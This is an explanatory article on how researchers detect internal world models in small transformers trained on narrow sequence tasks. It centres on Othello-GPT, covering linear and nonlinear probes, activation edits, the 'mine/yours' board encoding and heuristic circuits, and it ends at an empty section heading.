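# Internal world models in networks trained on narrow sequence tasks

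## What is a world model, and how is one found inside a network?

In research on neural networks, a world model is a network's internal representation of the process that produces its data. The process has a state, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. A network has a world model in this sense if a simple function can compute the state from the network's internal activity. Other fields use the term for something more demanding, usually the ability to predict an action's effects.

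Much of the research concerns small networks trained on a narrow domain, which is a single limited source of data such as the moves of one board game, paths through mazes, or taxi routes through one city. The data consist of moves or turns and never include the board or the map. Researchers can test whether such networks learn to represent the board or the map anyway, which is a small version of a larger dispute about language models.

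### Predicting the next token

The networks are sequence models, usually trained to predict the next token. A token is one unit of a sequence, such as a word or part of a word in text, a move in a game record, or a turn in a route. The network receives the sequence so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behavior) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over millions of sequences.

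Almost all of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another.

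Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information between the residual streams at different token positions, which is how an early move can affect a prediction forty moves later. In next-token prediction, a position can receive information only from earlier positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest position into scores for the next token. The networks are small by current standards. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared several domains using transformers with eight layers, 512 numbers in each vector and about 25 million weights.

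In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that predicts sequences well has memorized surface statistics, a long list of correlations among tokens, or represents the process that generates the sequences. The difference matters most on sequences unlike those in the training data, where accidental correlations can stop holding.

Researchers disagree about whether language models learn world models. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with that of his critics. Sutskever regards text as a projection of the world and thinks that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world. His critics attribute the models' abilities to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of memorized text.

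A network's accuracy on its task does not show whether it has a world model. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, show formally that many functions fit the training data perfectly. Some of them first recover the hidden variables behind the data and compute the answer from those, while others go straight from input to answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences; calling that table a model of the game would not be useful.

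### Why researchers use games and mazes

A researcher has to know what a state is to test whether a network represents it. Nobody can write down the state for ordinary prose. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed using chess because its rules are deterministic and software can compute the exact position after any series of moves. An experimenter can therefore grade a network square by square, check whether each predicted move is legal, and ask what would have followed from a different move. Their notation gives a move's starting and ending squares but not the piece, so a move from f1 to b5 is written f1b5.

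Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorize. In Othello, as in mazes and street grids, the researcher can know the true state while training the network only on the moves.

### Reading the state with a probe

The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. For a board game, the researcher runs the trained network on many games and records the activations of one layer after each move, along with the true board from game software. The probe learns to predict the content of each square from these activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held back from its training.

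A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer (empty, black, white) and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, usually an MLP with one hidden layer, can also respond to combinations of activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports arguments on both sides. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, but a powerful probe may also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations.

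Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured that risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the random tags. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag.

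| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it could memorize much more. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the check on a probe's accuracy. Selectivity is one reason to prefer linear probes where they work. When a linear probe fails, though, the researcher's choice of labels may be to blame. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) could read an Othello board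 with a linear probe once they labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Random tags suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that their wider use is less clear. Work on games mostly uses another baseline, a randomly initialized network, which has the same architecture but has not been trained. Its layers still pass on much of their input in scrambled form, so a probe can score well above chance on them. Only the trained network's margin over that score is evidence of something it learned.

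Brodjian and colleagues found a case where probes do no better on a trained network than on a random one. In Othello, a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers removed the color change and kept the other rules. Every game then fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color. Their probes recovered the board perfectly from both the trained network and a random one, and a linear probe also recovered it perfectly from the list of moves alone.

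### From presence to use

A clear margin over the baseline shows that training put information into the activations, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word the letters spelled from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent that word.

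Experiments support this worry. Belinkov describes some in which a linguistic property never varied in the training data, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks. In other experiments, researchers erased properties from a language model's activations and found that erasing a property that probes predicted well did not always hurt the model's performance much. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link in chess networks between the board that a probe reads and the move that the network predicts.

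The remedy is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations partway through a run and observes the output. Li, Hopkins and colleagues developed the version that later work on board games took up. The network processes a game, and the probe reads a board B from its activations. The researcher picks a board B′ that differs from B in one square, and adjusts the activations until the probe reads B′. With a nonlinear probe, the adjustment repeats a small step:

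x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the step size. The update is computed as in ordinary training, but it changes the activations and leaves the weights fixed. With a linear probe, it is enough to add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to x. The network then completes its forward pass. If it computes legal moves from the representation that the probe found, its predictions should now fit B′, even though the moves it received lead to a different board.

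This is harder in a transformer, because later layers can read unedited information from earlier positions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onward.

A successful intervention is strong evidence that the network uses the information a probe finds, but a failed one is harder to interpret. In Othello without color changes, Brodjian and colleagues could not get any edit to work even though the probes were perfect, as one would expect if color played no separate part in the prediction. Their result was less clear in a second domain, where two discs drift across a flat scene and the network receives each moment as a row of 128 brightness values. A linear probe accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the discs' positions and velocities, but edits along the probe's directions failed to move a disc in the predicted frame.

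The researchers then trained a small network to produce activations from a desired state. Overwriting the original activations with its output worked. Their explanation is that the transformer builds the next frame layer by layer, without ever forming a settled representation of where the discs are, and that the overwriting succeeded by imitating the partly built frame. So an edit can fail because the probe found the wrong thing to edit, and it can succeed by changing something other than the state the researcher had in mind.

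Probes, and edits based on them, also require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. This isn't necessary with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It uses directions instead of single neurons because a single neuron often responds to many distinct concepts, as OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* observes. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for from the inputs that activate it. For instance, the online catalog Neuronpedia labels one direction in the language model GPT-2 "sentiments or opinions expressed in text".

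### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turned this practice into a definition. They treat a network as a function from inputs, X, to outputs, Y, and cut it at some internal point. The part before the cut maps X to the activations at the cut, Z, and the part after it maps Z to Y. The inputs come from a world, W, through some process of observation, and the network has no other access to W.

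A world model, M, is a simplified description of the world, W. The network's activations, Z, contain M if a simple function of Z gives the same result as describing W directly. The description of W must be simple too, and the researcher has to fix in advance what counts as simple. Otherwise, any function of the activations would be a model of something. "Simple" often means linear, but it can also mean the value of a single neuron or, for the description of W, one that a person could readily give. The match only has to be approximate, so the definition allows for a network that relies partly on a world model and partly on rules of thumb.

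One example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was recurrent, an older design that carries a running state from one character to the next. In this network the state had 4,096 units, and one of them turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, against 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096.

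| Symbol | What it stands for | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world behind the data | People writing reviews, with their feelings |
| X | Input | The text of the review so far |
| Z | Activations | The 4,096 units |
| M | World model | The writer's sentiment |
| Y | Output | The next character |

Four further terms separate interesting cases from trivial ones. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change smoothly over time. For a system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are typically enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A network trained on such readings could therefore contain a detailed representation of the system that was already in its input.

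How much the sentiment neuron adds depends on which operations on the text count as "simple". The neuron easily beats a readout from single characters, because no single character reveals a review's tone. But Radford and colleagues also list an earlier classifier, based on words and short phrases, that scored 91.9 percent on the same film reviews. If counting phrases is a simple operation, the neuron adds very little.

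A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would have to represent sentiment, so finding sentiment there would be unsurprising. Radford's network output characters and was trained without sentiment labels. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.

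A world model is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at +1 while the network generated text, the network produced positive reviews. At −1, it produced negative reviews with an occasional positive sentence. A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output. The sentiment unit is far from complete, because a reviewer's sentiment does not determine the next letter. Completeness is a more realistic aim in a board game where the task is to name the legal moves, because the board and the player to move determine the right answer.

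Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the neuron and trained a new sentiment classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.8 percent on the film reviews and rose slightly on another set of reviews. On that second set, 100 units picked at random usually did better than the neuron alone. Much of the information about sentiment is therefore also present elsewhere in the network. The experiment tested only classifiers built on top of the network, so it does not contradict the finding that the neuron's value affects what the network writes.

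### Forward models and behavioral tests

All these criteria concern the present state, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Those effects are central in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual definition as three probability distributions: one for the next state given the current state and an action (a forward model), one for what the system observes in a given state, and one for the reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit when a system can query it directly to simulate future states, and so compare plans before acting.

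In such systems, engineers usually build the forward model as a separate component, so no one has to search for it. The model works if it predicts the correct next state for an action, even one that is never taken, and remains accurate when its own predictions are fed back in as input. Being able to read the current board from a network's activations with a probe isn't evidence that the network can do this.

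Behavioral definitions judge a network only by its outputs. Toshniwal and colleagues, for example, prompted a chess network with the opening moves of a game followed by f1, the square where a bishop stood, and took the next token as the square to which the network would move it. Bishops move diagonally, so an answer of g1 would suggest that the network had not tracked which piece was on f1, while g2 would suggest that it had not tracked the pawn on that square.

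Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter test to networks trained on taxi routes. The test compares a network's predictions about what can follow two whole histories. The predictions should match if both histories lead to the same state and differ if they don't.

Zhang and colleagues propose another standard, under which a network learns the world model only if it recovers all the hidden variables that generate the data, up to a simple transformation. A network that accurately tracks only one fact, such as a reviewer's mood, would meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard but not this one.

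A network can have a world model by one definition but not by another. The tic-tac-toe lookup table would pass any behavioral test that stayed within its entries, though it has no internal board for a probe to find. The opposite case is more common in practice. A network can have an internal board that probes decode accurately and that edits can change, yet still choose some moves by shortcuts that ignore the board. Such a network would meet the criteria for a causal world model but treat two routes to the same position differently.

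## Does a network trained only on Othello moves represent the board?

The most closely studied example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue records of Othello games. Researchers can use a probe to recover nearly the whole board from its activations, and editing those activations changes the predicted moves to match the edited board. Later researchers found a simpler form of this representation and tested how much of the network's behavior it explains.

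### The game and the training data

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the center squares at the start, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own color. The opposing discs in every such line then flip to the player's color. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

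The record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues use a letter for the row and a number for the column, so C4 is directly below B4. The occupied squares are easy to work out from the record, because discs stay on the board once placed. The colors are harder, because a disc can flip many times and each flip depends on the colors of other discs at that moment.

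Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, which are never empty. The tokens are arbitrary index numbers, so nothing in the input shows that C4 and B4 are neighbors. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its weights were random before training.

The researchers trained separate copies of the network on two sets of games. The synthetic set has 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The championship set has about 140,000 games between human players, 80 percent of which were used for training. The human players were trying to win, so their moves contain information about strategy. In the synthetic games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, but the network has to learn which moves are legal from data that show only the move played.

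### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave each network the opening moves of games kept out of training and checked whether the move with the highest predicted probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17 percent for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

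Memorized games could explain this. To test that, the researchers trained a network on another 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data. The network had seen none of the test sequences, yet its top choice was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time. Some boards in the test games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves. The result rules out memorization of whole games, though the network could still be using a large collection of more general shortcuts.

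The top choice is also a lenient measure, because it ignores the probability the network gives to other moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability on every illegal move in 1,000 games. The total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, close to the end. They sorted illegal moves into three classes: moves onto an occupied square, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. When a game contained an illegal move, linear probes on the activations usually detected that it was illegal and identified its class.

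### Reading the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 percent. The table shows each kind of probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

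On the network trained on synthetic games, the nonlinear probe misclassified about one square per board, while the linear probe misclassified about 13. The nonlinear probe's greater power can't account for this difference, because on the untrained network it did almost no better than the linear probe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum of the activations.

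The nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3 percent after the network's first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh, then rose to 4.6 percent after the last. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on discs that had kept their color for some time, and less accurate on discs that had just flipped or had stayed the same for very long.

### Editing the board

The next experiment tested whether the network uses this representation. An opening position shows what an edit to the representation should do. White starts with discs on D5 and E4, and black starts with discs on D4 and E5. Black plays C5, which encloses D5 and turns it black. White can now reply on C4, C6 or E6.

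Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white again. On that board, C6 is no longer legal, because no black disc lies between C6 and the white disc on E4. Three new moves, B5, D3 and F5, become legal. A network that computes its predictions from the board should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the new moves. It could not have learned this response from games that reached the edited board, because no real game can reach it. Five discs are on the board only after black's first move, which always leaves four black discs and one white one, whereas the edited board has three black discs and two white ones.

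Li, Hopkins and colleagues made 1,000 such edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. They used the small gradient steps described in the previous section and edited only the latest token position. The edits worked best when they began at layer 4 and continued through layer 8. Repeating an edit across layers helped it persist. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's color at one layer, but the probe on the next layer showed the original color again. After they edited further layers, the original color stopped coming back.

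To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and took that many of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among those predictions counted as one error, and so did each legal move missing from them.

| Boards after the edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

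Each wrong move counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 errors means about six wrong moves in 100 tests. The edits worked at least as well on the unreachable boards. That result is harder to explain by memorization, because a network that had only stored suitable replies to familiar positions would have none for these boards.

The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. The researchers recorded the probability of the network's top move, changed one square in the activations and measured how far the probability fell. They repeated this for every other square and colored the board according to the results. They call the picture a "latent" saliency map because it shows the importance of squares on the network's internal board, whereas ordinary saliency maps show the importance of parts of the input.

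The squares with high values were almost exactly those that made the move legal in the network trained on random games, but many other squares also had high values in the network trained on championship games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues attribute this difference to strategy, since an expert's choice of move depends on the whole board. Less precise edits may also contribute, because even the best probe on the championship network misread 9.4 percent of squares.

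### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabeled the discs, which got a linear probe to work on the network trained on synthetic games. They labeled a disc "mine" if it had the color of the player about to move, and "yours" if it had the opponent's color.

The opening moves show how different the two sets of labels are. Suppose white answers black's C5 with C6. That move encloses the disc on D5 diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The disc on E5 stays black throughout.

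| Position | Player to move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White, "yours" | Black, "mine" |
| After black plays C5 | White | Black, "yours" | Black, "yours" |
| After white plays C6 | Black | White, "yours" | Black, "mine" |

The disc on D5 is "yours" to the player to move every time, even though it flips twice. The label of the disc on E5 changes with every move because the turn alternates while the disc keeps its color.

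This explains why the first linear probes failed. A direction in the activations that represents "mine" indicates a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns, so a linear probe using it can't separate black from white over a whole game. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is, which means the earlier nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation itself.

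With the new labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's linear probe was 99.6 percent accurate, or wrong about one square in every four boards. A linear probe with the black and white labels got no higher than 75 percent, and a nonlinear one reached 98.7 percent. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8 percent.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reported nearly the same result for a network they trained themselves, with 99.5 percent for relative labels and 75.8 percent for colors. They point out that relative labels suit the task. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of the player's own discs and the opponent's.

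Linear probes also make editing simpler, because adding a multiple of one probe direction at each layer is enough. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for its square. They also removed discs, which the earlier experiments had not tried, by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient steps, nonlinear probe | Adding one vector |
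|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The success of such a simple edit largely answers a possible objection to the original experiment. Gradient steps through a nonlinear probe can change the activations in complicated ways, and might have found some unusual pattern that produced the right moves without changing a representation of the board. Adding a fixed vector is much less likely to do that.

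*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found no linear copy of the board at layer 5 beyond the one its first probe read. The researchers trained a linear probe that was 99.4 percent accurate, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 percent accurate, no better than picking one of three labels at random. The test could have missed a nonlinear copy.

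### Is the board model learned, emergent and causal?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *learned* only if an equally simple function couldn't have read it from the input. The occupied squares on an Othello board fail this test because a weighted sum of the moves is enough to identify them, so only the colors of the discs can show that the network has learned a world model.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a baseline classifier that is given which player placed each disc but ignores flips. It correctly labels 80 percent of squares as black, white or empty. The linear probe for colors scores only 74 percent on Othello-GPT's activations, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned the board. With relative labels (current player's, opponent's or empty), the baseline reaches 81 percent and the linear probe reaches 99 percent, which is good evidence that the network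 computes the effects of flips. The result also fits Brodjian and colleagues' finding that, in a game without flips, probes did as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

The board is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. The rules of the game make such a function implausible, because many different boards allow the same legal moves and so require the same prediction. For example, when one empty square is left, the correct output is at most one move. More than half of the 63 discs lie on no straight line through that square, so their colors do not affect the correct output.

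The edits show that the representation is causal, but Hazineh and colleagues found that this isn't true of every network with a readable board. They trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest had one layer and a single attention head (one unit that copies information between positions), and its top choice was still legal about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes read the board from the one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where their accuracy was 90.8 percent. But changing the board in the activations didn't change the one-layer networks' predictions in the expected way, although it did in a network with four layers and one attention head per layer.

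Hazineh and colleagues also used edits to find where the full network uses the board. They took two possible continuations of a game and changed the activations for one to match the board produced by the other. They edited one layer at a time and compared the resulting next-move scores with those for the other continuation. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, even though probes there were close to their highest accuracy. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board information by this stage.

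It is less certain whether the model is *causally complete*. The very low error rates after edits suggest that Othello-GPT comes close. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right, so those early predictions must come from something simpler than the whole board. The board representation still affects predictions at this stage, since edits after move 30 left an average of only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 with no edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use Othello-GPT as an example of a network that combines a world model with brittle rules of thumb.

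### Other networks trained on Othello

The experiments above all used the same basic network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. Models first trained on ordinary text did no better than those that were not, and they often did worse when trained on fewer games. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

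Yuan and Søgaard also report accuracy of up to 99 percent in "unsupervised grounding", which they explain as identifying the right positions on a board without any training on boards. The experiments they describe in detail compare the models with one another, not with a board. They took the final-layer activations of two models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

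The unsupervised version finds the map without using information about which activations come from the same point in a game. It first adjusts the map until a separate classifier can no longer distinguish the converted activations from the other model's real ones. It then refines the map by matching the most similar pairs. The final scores, measured as average cosine similarity, ranged from 72.6 to 97.2 percent, where 100 percent means that two vectors point in the same direction.

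High scores mean that two models arrange the stages of a game in similar ways, but the shared arrangement need not be a board. Both models receive the same moves, so they could share any feature of those moves. The models compared here were also trained on only 20,000 games each. With that much synthetic data, their top choices were illegal 27 to 38 percent of the time, so they probably did not share an accurate model of the position. Yuan and Søgaard made no edits to test whether the models use what they share. Their more direct evidence of a spatial layout is a set of examples from two of the models, in which the square whose internal vector was most similar to the predicted square's was next to it on the board.

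### Shared structure across the squares

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Probe training does not require the directions for neighboring squares to be related, but when Li, Hopkins and colleagues plotted their probes' weights in three dimensions, the points formed a distorted version of the board's grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the weights of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's probes in two dimensions and shows a clearer grid, with recognizable rows and columns. These plots are weak evidence on their own, because probes on an untrained network also produced a jumbled grid.

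Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested for this structure with a new kind of probe. It has one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them to produce a score:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for square s, and f_c is the vector for label c. The matrix B is a linear function of the network's activations and records which label goes with which square. For each square, the probe picks the label with the highest score. All squares share the same three label vectors, so the probe can't learn a separate meaning of "mine" for each square.

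This probe read the board with 99 percent accuracy using 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. One of the two label dimensions separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The probe has 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions. When Lee and colleagues used a standard compression technique to shrink the ordinary linear probes to about the same size, accuracy fell to 85 percent. The separation into squares and labels therefore captures something about the directions that general compression misses.

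The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60 percent of these were its neighbors on the board. How far apart two squares were in rows and columns accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

Some of this comes from the game itself, because neighboring discs often have related colors. To measure that part, the researchers replaced the network's activations with artificial ones that encoded real Othello boards as sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and label. The same kind of probe then gave 24 percent, so more than half of the effect comes from how the network encodes the board.

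Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The probe shows that the board directions can be described as combinations of separate representations of squares and labels. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that Othello-GPT itself stores the two separately and then combines them, and they leave open how the network's layers produce the directions.

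## How does the Othello network work out the board from the moves?

A person can work out the board after 40 moves of Othello by replaying the game, placing each disc and turning over the discs it encloses. Othello-GPT can't replay the game this way within one prediction, because it has eight layers and a game can run to 60 moves.

The limit comes from the order of a transformer's computation. When an attention head attends to an earlier move, it reads that position's residual stream as it stood at the start of the same layer. If the network completes the board for move 29 in its sixth layer, that board can affect the computation for move 30 only from the seventh layer onward. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) show in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that, in general, a transformer that updates a state one step at a time needs one layer per step, so eight layers would cover about eight moves.

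The network has to work out each board largely in parallel, from the moves and any partial results computed at earlier positions in the sequence. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes the board representation partly to "pre-caching", in which a network computes something at one position that later positions will use.

Working out the board is difficult because discs change color during the game. An average move flips 2.2 discs, according to Brodjian and colleagues, which comes to roughly 130 flips in a full game.

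### Empty squares

To work out which squares are empty, the network only has to collect the moves so far. The first layer's attention heads do most of this by copying each move to later positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the weights to calculate what each attention head writes when it copies a given move, and compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. Copying the token for A4 thus marks A4 as not empty. Their probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8 percent accuracy before the first attention heads and 98.9 percent immediately after them.

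*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a researcher's working note, traces the circuit further. For each of the 60 playable squares, the first layer's MLP has one neuron that fires only when a player has just moved there. One attention head brings in the move before the latest one, and another brings in the move before that. Other heads cover older moves, but the researcher checked the mechanism in detail only for the two most recent moves.

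Several of these heads attend to every second move. Two follow the player who moved last, and three follow that player's opponent. Since the players normally alternate, this sorts the discs by who placed them, which gives a first approximation of their colors. Garg's baseline classifier, which uses only who placed each disc, labels 81 percent of squares correctly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's linear probe reached 90.9 percent after the first layer, so the network has already accounted for some flips by then. Accuracy rises gradually until the seventh layer, so no single layer produces the whole board.

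### The "flipped" feature

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped the disc there. A linear probe for these flips had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 after the first layer and 97 after the sixth. F1 penalizes both missed flips and false alarms.

The feature affects the network's predictions. The researchers took a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. The predicted moves shifted toward the ones that would be legal if the disc had kept its color. The average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

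A player replaying the game would need exactly this information to update the board after each move. The network can't apply such updates one after another, so it is unclear what the feature contributes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg treat it as a clue to the rest of the circuit, which they did not trace.

### Legal moves before the board

Late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. To show this, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer and found the first one at which the legal moves all ranked above the illegal ones. The legal moves began to appear before the full board at about move 30, and did so more often as the game went on.

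One misread square in a far corner makes the whole board count as incomplete, which may seem unfair, so the researchers repeated the comparison with looser requirements. They first counted a board as complete when 90 percent of its squares were right, and then checked only the squares that make each legal move legal. Late in the game, the moves still often came first.

Simpler cues may be enough at that stage. Few squares are still empty, and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so the network could combine emptiness with a rough feature such as whether the square is on the border. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that several circuits work side by side, some of which don't use the full board. They also consider that early layers may make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board. Either explanation would fit the finding that edits to the board still change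 the predictions after move 30.

### A bag of heuristics

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, by Melanie Mitchell, describes a general account of how the network computes the board, proposed in 2024 by a group of students in a research training program. In this account, the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each apply to a small part of the board, rather than a compact algorithm. Individual rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict one another, but together they almost always give the right board.

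Another working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes the best-documented example, neuron 421 in the second layer. The neuron responds to moves at A4, a cell on the top edge of the board with B4, C4 and D4 below it in the same column. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", which here means the player who has just moved.

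The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can enclose discs in the column below it. But the move may instead enclose discs along the top row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. The researcher examined 50 games and found 13 in which B4 or C4 did not become "yours" after A4.

| Situation after A4 | Games | Neuron 421 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Stays off | No wrong update |
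| B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | Fires | Wrong update, which later layers correct |

In the seven games where the neuron misfired, the network reached the right answer by the fifth layer. The researcher also traced how the neuron stays off when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about B4 to the position where A4 is played. If B4 has not appeared by then, a first-layer neuron fires and suppresses neuron 421.

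This evidence is detailed but covers a very small part of the network. In the one case the researcher measured, the rule accounted for 20 to 25 percent of the change in how the network labeled C4 between the first and second layers. The researcher only conjectures that the whole board comes from a great many rules of this kind.

### Extracting rules with decision trees

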